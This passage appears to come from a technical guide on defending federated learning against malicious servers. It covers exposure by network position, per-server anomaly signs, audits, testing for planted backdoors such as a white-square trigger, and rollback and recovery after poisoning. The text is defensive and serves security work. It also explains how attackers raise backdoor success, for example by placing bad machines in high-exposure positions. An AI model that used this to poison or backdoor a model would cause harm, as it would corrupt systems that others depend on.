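Suppose five machines are connected in a line, and each gives a third of the weight to each neighbour and the rest to itself. Over two rounds, the exposure is 0.19 if the bad machine is at the end of the line and 0.33 if it is in the middle. Calculating exposure requires no training runs, so a tester can compare many placements with little computation.

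BALANCE is a defence in which each machine ignores models that differ too much from its own. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated an earlier test of it with 20 machines, four of them bad, and measured how often a backdoor worked on the honest machines. Moving the four bad machines to high-exposure positions raised the success rate from 39.2% to 99.8% in a random network and from 16.0% to 82.4% in a ring. They used only MNIST and assumed a fixed network that the attacker knew.

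A bad server's position in the network doesn't matter when every server reports directly to one coordinator, but it still matters which servers or devices the test makes bad. In the fifteen-server job, the test should make all the hosting company's servers bad at once. When the servers hold unequal data, the bad ones should include the only server with owl pictures. When edge servers act as aggregators, the test should put three bad devices in each of three groups of five, as in the earlier example where nine devices controlled the model.

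### Signs to record for each server

Once training starts, the coordinator should keep a record for each server and round. Most signs of a bad server also have innocent explanations.

| What to record | What it can reveal | Honest causes that look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the update | Enormous values, a flipped bit, or a server that did no work | A rare example in the batch, or more training steps than usual |
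| Direction compared with the combined update | Reversed signs, or a steady push one way | The only server with a rare class |
| Distance from other servers' updates | A false update if large, copying or collusion if very small | Unusual data, or two servers with nearly the same data |
| Change from the server's own past updates | A server that has turned bad, or a chip that has begun to fail | A new sensor or a change of season |
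| Late and missing replies | Old updates sent again, or deliberate stalling | A slow link, a power cut or an overheated machine |
| Audit results | Wrong arithmetic or invented gradients | Different rounding on another kind of chip |

Long records help detect attacks that are too small to distinguish from honest variation in a single round. Suppose a bad server shifts its gradient in one direction by half the usual scatter. Averaged over 100 rounds, the random scatter shrinks to a tenth, and the shift is then five times as large as the remaining scatter. An honest server with unusual data also produces a lasting shift, so this works best when the coordinator assigns similar data to every server. The coordinator should also add up the shifts for all the servers of one owner.

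An alarm should normally lead to an audit before expulsion. Twenty honest servers send 20,000 updates in 1,000 rounds. If a threshold wrongly flags one honest update in a thousand, it raises 20 false alarms, enough to expel all twenty servers.

When edge servers act as aggregators, the coordinator may see only group results. Gouge (2025), in *Securing Multi-Layer Federated Learning*, trained a neural network to flag groups that contain a bad device, then used each device's group memberships to work out which one was responsible. One version uses Bayesian inference. Suppose a device has a 10% chance of being bad, and the detector flags 90% of the groups containing it if it is bad and 20% if it is honest. After three of its groups in a row are flagged, the chance that it is bad is 91%. The method can single out one device only if the groups change between rounds.

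### Testing for a backdoor

Overall accuracy rarely reveals a backdoor, even if some test examples contain the trigger, the feature that activates the backdoor. In the earlier traffic-camera example, suppose five of 10,000 test pictures show a vehicle with the attacker's sticker. A backdoor that works every time would lower accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

The coordinator can test its defence by planting a backdoor in the small copy of the job. Gabrielli and Tolomei, for example, had bad machines add a white square to the corner of some pictures and label them all "0". They then put the same square on test pictures of other digits and counted how often the model answered "0".

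Such a test can show that a defence fails to stop a known kind of backdoor, but not that the real model is clean, because the coordinator doesn't know the attacker's trigger. Even a three-by-three square of black and white pixels allows 346,112 combinations of pattern and position in an MNIST picture, and an attacker can use any other shape. Separate tests on rare but natural inputs, such as night-time pictures or unusual vehicles, can find backdoors that ordinary objects set off, but only if the coordinator thinks to test those objects.

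A backdoor's success rate can also vary a lot between rounds. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages it over the last tenth of training, and also reports its variation and the model's ordinary accuracy. In one of the paper's tests on tabular data, a backdoor reached a high success rate but ordinary accuracy collapsed, which a coordinator would notice at once. Other attacks, including the stronger ones on text, worked well with little loss of accuracy.

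### After an alarm

Suppose the coordinator catches a server sending false gradients in round 500. The server last passed an audit in round 430, and the coordinator saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 50 rounds. Any of the server's gradients since round 430 may be false, and the checkpoint from round 450 could already contain 20 of them. The coordinator should therefore return to the checkpoint from round 400 and repeat the 100 rounds without the server. It should also restore any momentum averages and reputation scores from round 400, since false gradients may have affected the later values.

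Even round 400 may not be early enough, because the audit in round 430 showed only that one gradient was correct. If the coordinator audits 2% of rounds and the server cheats in 10% of rounds, the server has a 45% chance of going undetected for the first 400 rounds. By then it would have sent about 40 false gradients.

If the coordinator assigned the data and kept the server's gradients, it can recompute all 400 of them. It needs the parameters from each round, which it can rebuild from the checkpoints and the stored combined gradients. In a job with 20 servers, recomputing the gradients takes about as much computation as 20 rounds of training. If the first false gradient came in round 137, the coordinator should return to round 100. It should also check the owner's other servers before training resumes.

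When the data is private, the coordinator can't recompute anything and has to choose a checkpoint from the recorded signs. In *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024) estimate how strongly the bad servers affected each stored model and return to the latest one for which this estimate is below a set limit. To save space, they store updates only from the rounds and participants that changed the model most.

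Excluding the server without rolling the model back leaves the server's past influence in place. *FedTrident* (2026) proposes subtracting the server's accumulated updates, which takes little computation but is inexact because later gradients depended on those updates. Suppose a false update raised a parameter by 1.0 and honest servers have since undone 0.6 of that. Subtracting 1.0 would leave the parameter 0.6 too low.

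*FedRecover* (2022) keeps every past model and update, then estimates what the honest participants would have sent without the attack. It occasionally requests exact updates from them to correct its estimates. When Khan and colleagues tested it, the recovered model's accuracy was 11 percentage points below the original on handwriting and 19 points below on CIFAR-10. In one comparison with the same amount of communication, retraining from scratch reached about 80% and FedRecover about 76%. The stored updates for a digit classifier took about 200 gigabytes. *PDLRecover* (2025) adds that such an archive exposes participants' past updates to a curious server.

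*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) describes a newer method that stores only the bad participants' updates from the last few rounds and uses them to construct updates that counteract the attack. The method reduced the attack success rate to near zero and matched the accuracy of retraining in far fewer rounds. But if a backdoor is possible and the coordinator can't establish when the cheating began, retraining from scratch with the remaining servers is the safest choice.

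The coordinator can also undo sudden damage automatically. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) describes a system that cancels a round and returns to the last approved checkpoint if the loss rises too much. In its experiments, training sometimes failed to recover from a severe attack by itself, even when several good rounds had come before the attack. The check does little against slow damage. If it compared each round only with the one before and allowed a rise of 1%, the loss could grow to 2.7 times its original value in 100 rounds.

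None of this works if attackers can alter the checkpoints. Dang and colleagues recommend signing them and writing an incident procedure in advance. The coordinator should keep old checkpoints until the end of the run, because it may not discover an early attack until late in the run.

### How well the published evidence transfers

Most experiments on these defences simulate the servers on a few GPUs and train small image classifiers. *SparseFed* (2021) describes its simulations as imperfect because its researchers had no real federated data from tens of thousands of devices. Experimental settings also vary so much that results are hard to combine. Dang and colleagues compare two studies of centred clipping on CIFAR-10 with unequal data. Under the same type of hidden attack, one reports 59% accuracy with a quarter of the participants malicious, and the other reports an error of about 90% with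 more than twelve attackers.

A few studies come closer to real conditions, each in a different way:

- *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) used three Raspberry Pi computers alongside a GPU server to simulate 100 participants, but its data were standard sets of small pictures.
- Sheikhi and colleagues used traffic records from their own 5G test network, with a very small model.
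- Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B ran on strangers' machines over the internet, but their published accounts report no deliberate attack on the runs.
- The studies of silent data corruption measured real faults, in data centres.

Researchers disagree about whether simulations make attacks look too strong or too weak. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) concluded that federated learning in commercial use is highly robust even with simple defences that need little computation. Khan and colleagues found that plain averaging withstood their attack in a simulation with about 300,000 participants when fewer than 2% were malicious. Chen and colleagues also found that backdoors became less reliable when the coordinator drew participants at random and at most 10% were malicious. Their published results cover only backdoors and plain averaging, so they don't show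 how much easier it is to wreck a model in idealised tests than in realistic ones.

*XFED* (2026), by contrast, rejects the view that plain averaging is enough. It reports an attack that seriously damages models even though the attackers don't cooperate with each other and know nothing about the defence. Of the defences it tested, FLTrust, which compares updates with one computed from a small trusted dataset, was the most consistent. But on shopping data, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when the trusted examples became less representative.

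The reassuring results apply better to a project with thousands of phones than to a job with twenty edge servers, where every server may take part in every round and one owner may control a third of them. Random selection also gives limited protection. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker must control 71 of 100 participants to have at least four among the ten selected in 99% of rounds. But an attacker with only 20 still has four or more among the ten in about 11% of rounds, and under plain averaging a single round is enough to ruin the model.

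A coordinator can get better evidence from a short pilot on the servers it has admitted. It can add a few of its own machines that send false gradients, and see whether the defence stops them despite the real mix of chips, slow links and missing replies. It should throw the pilot model away afterwards.
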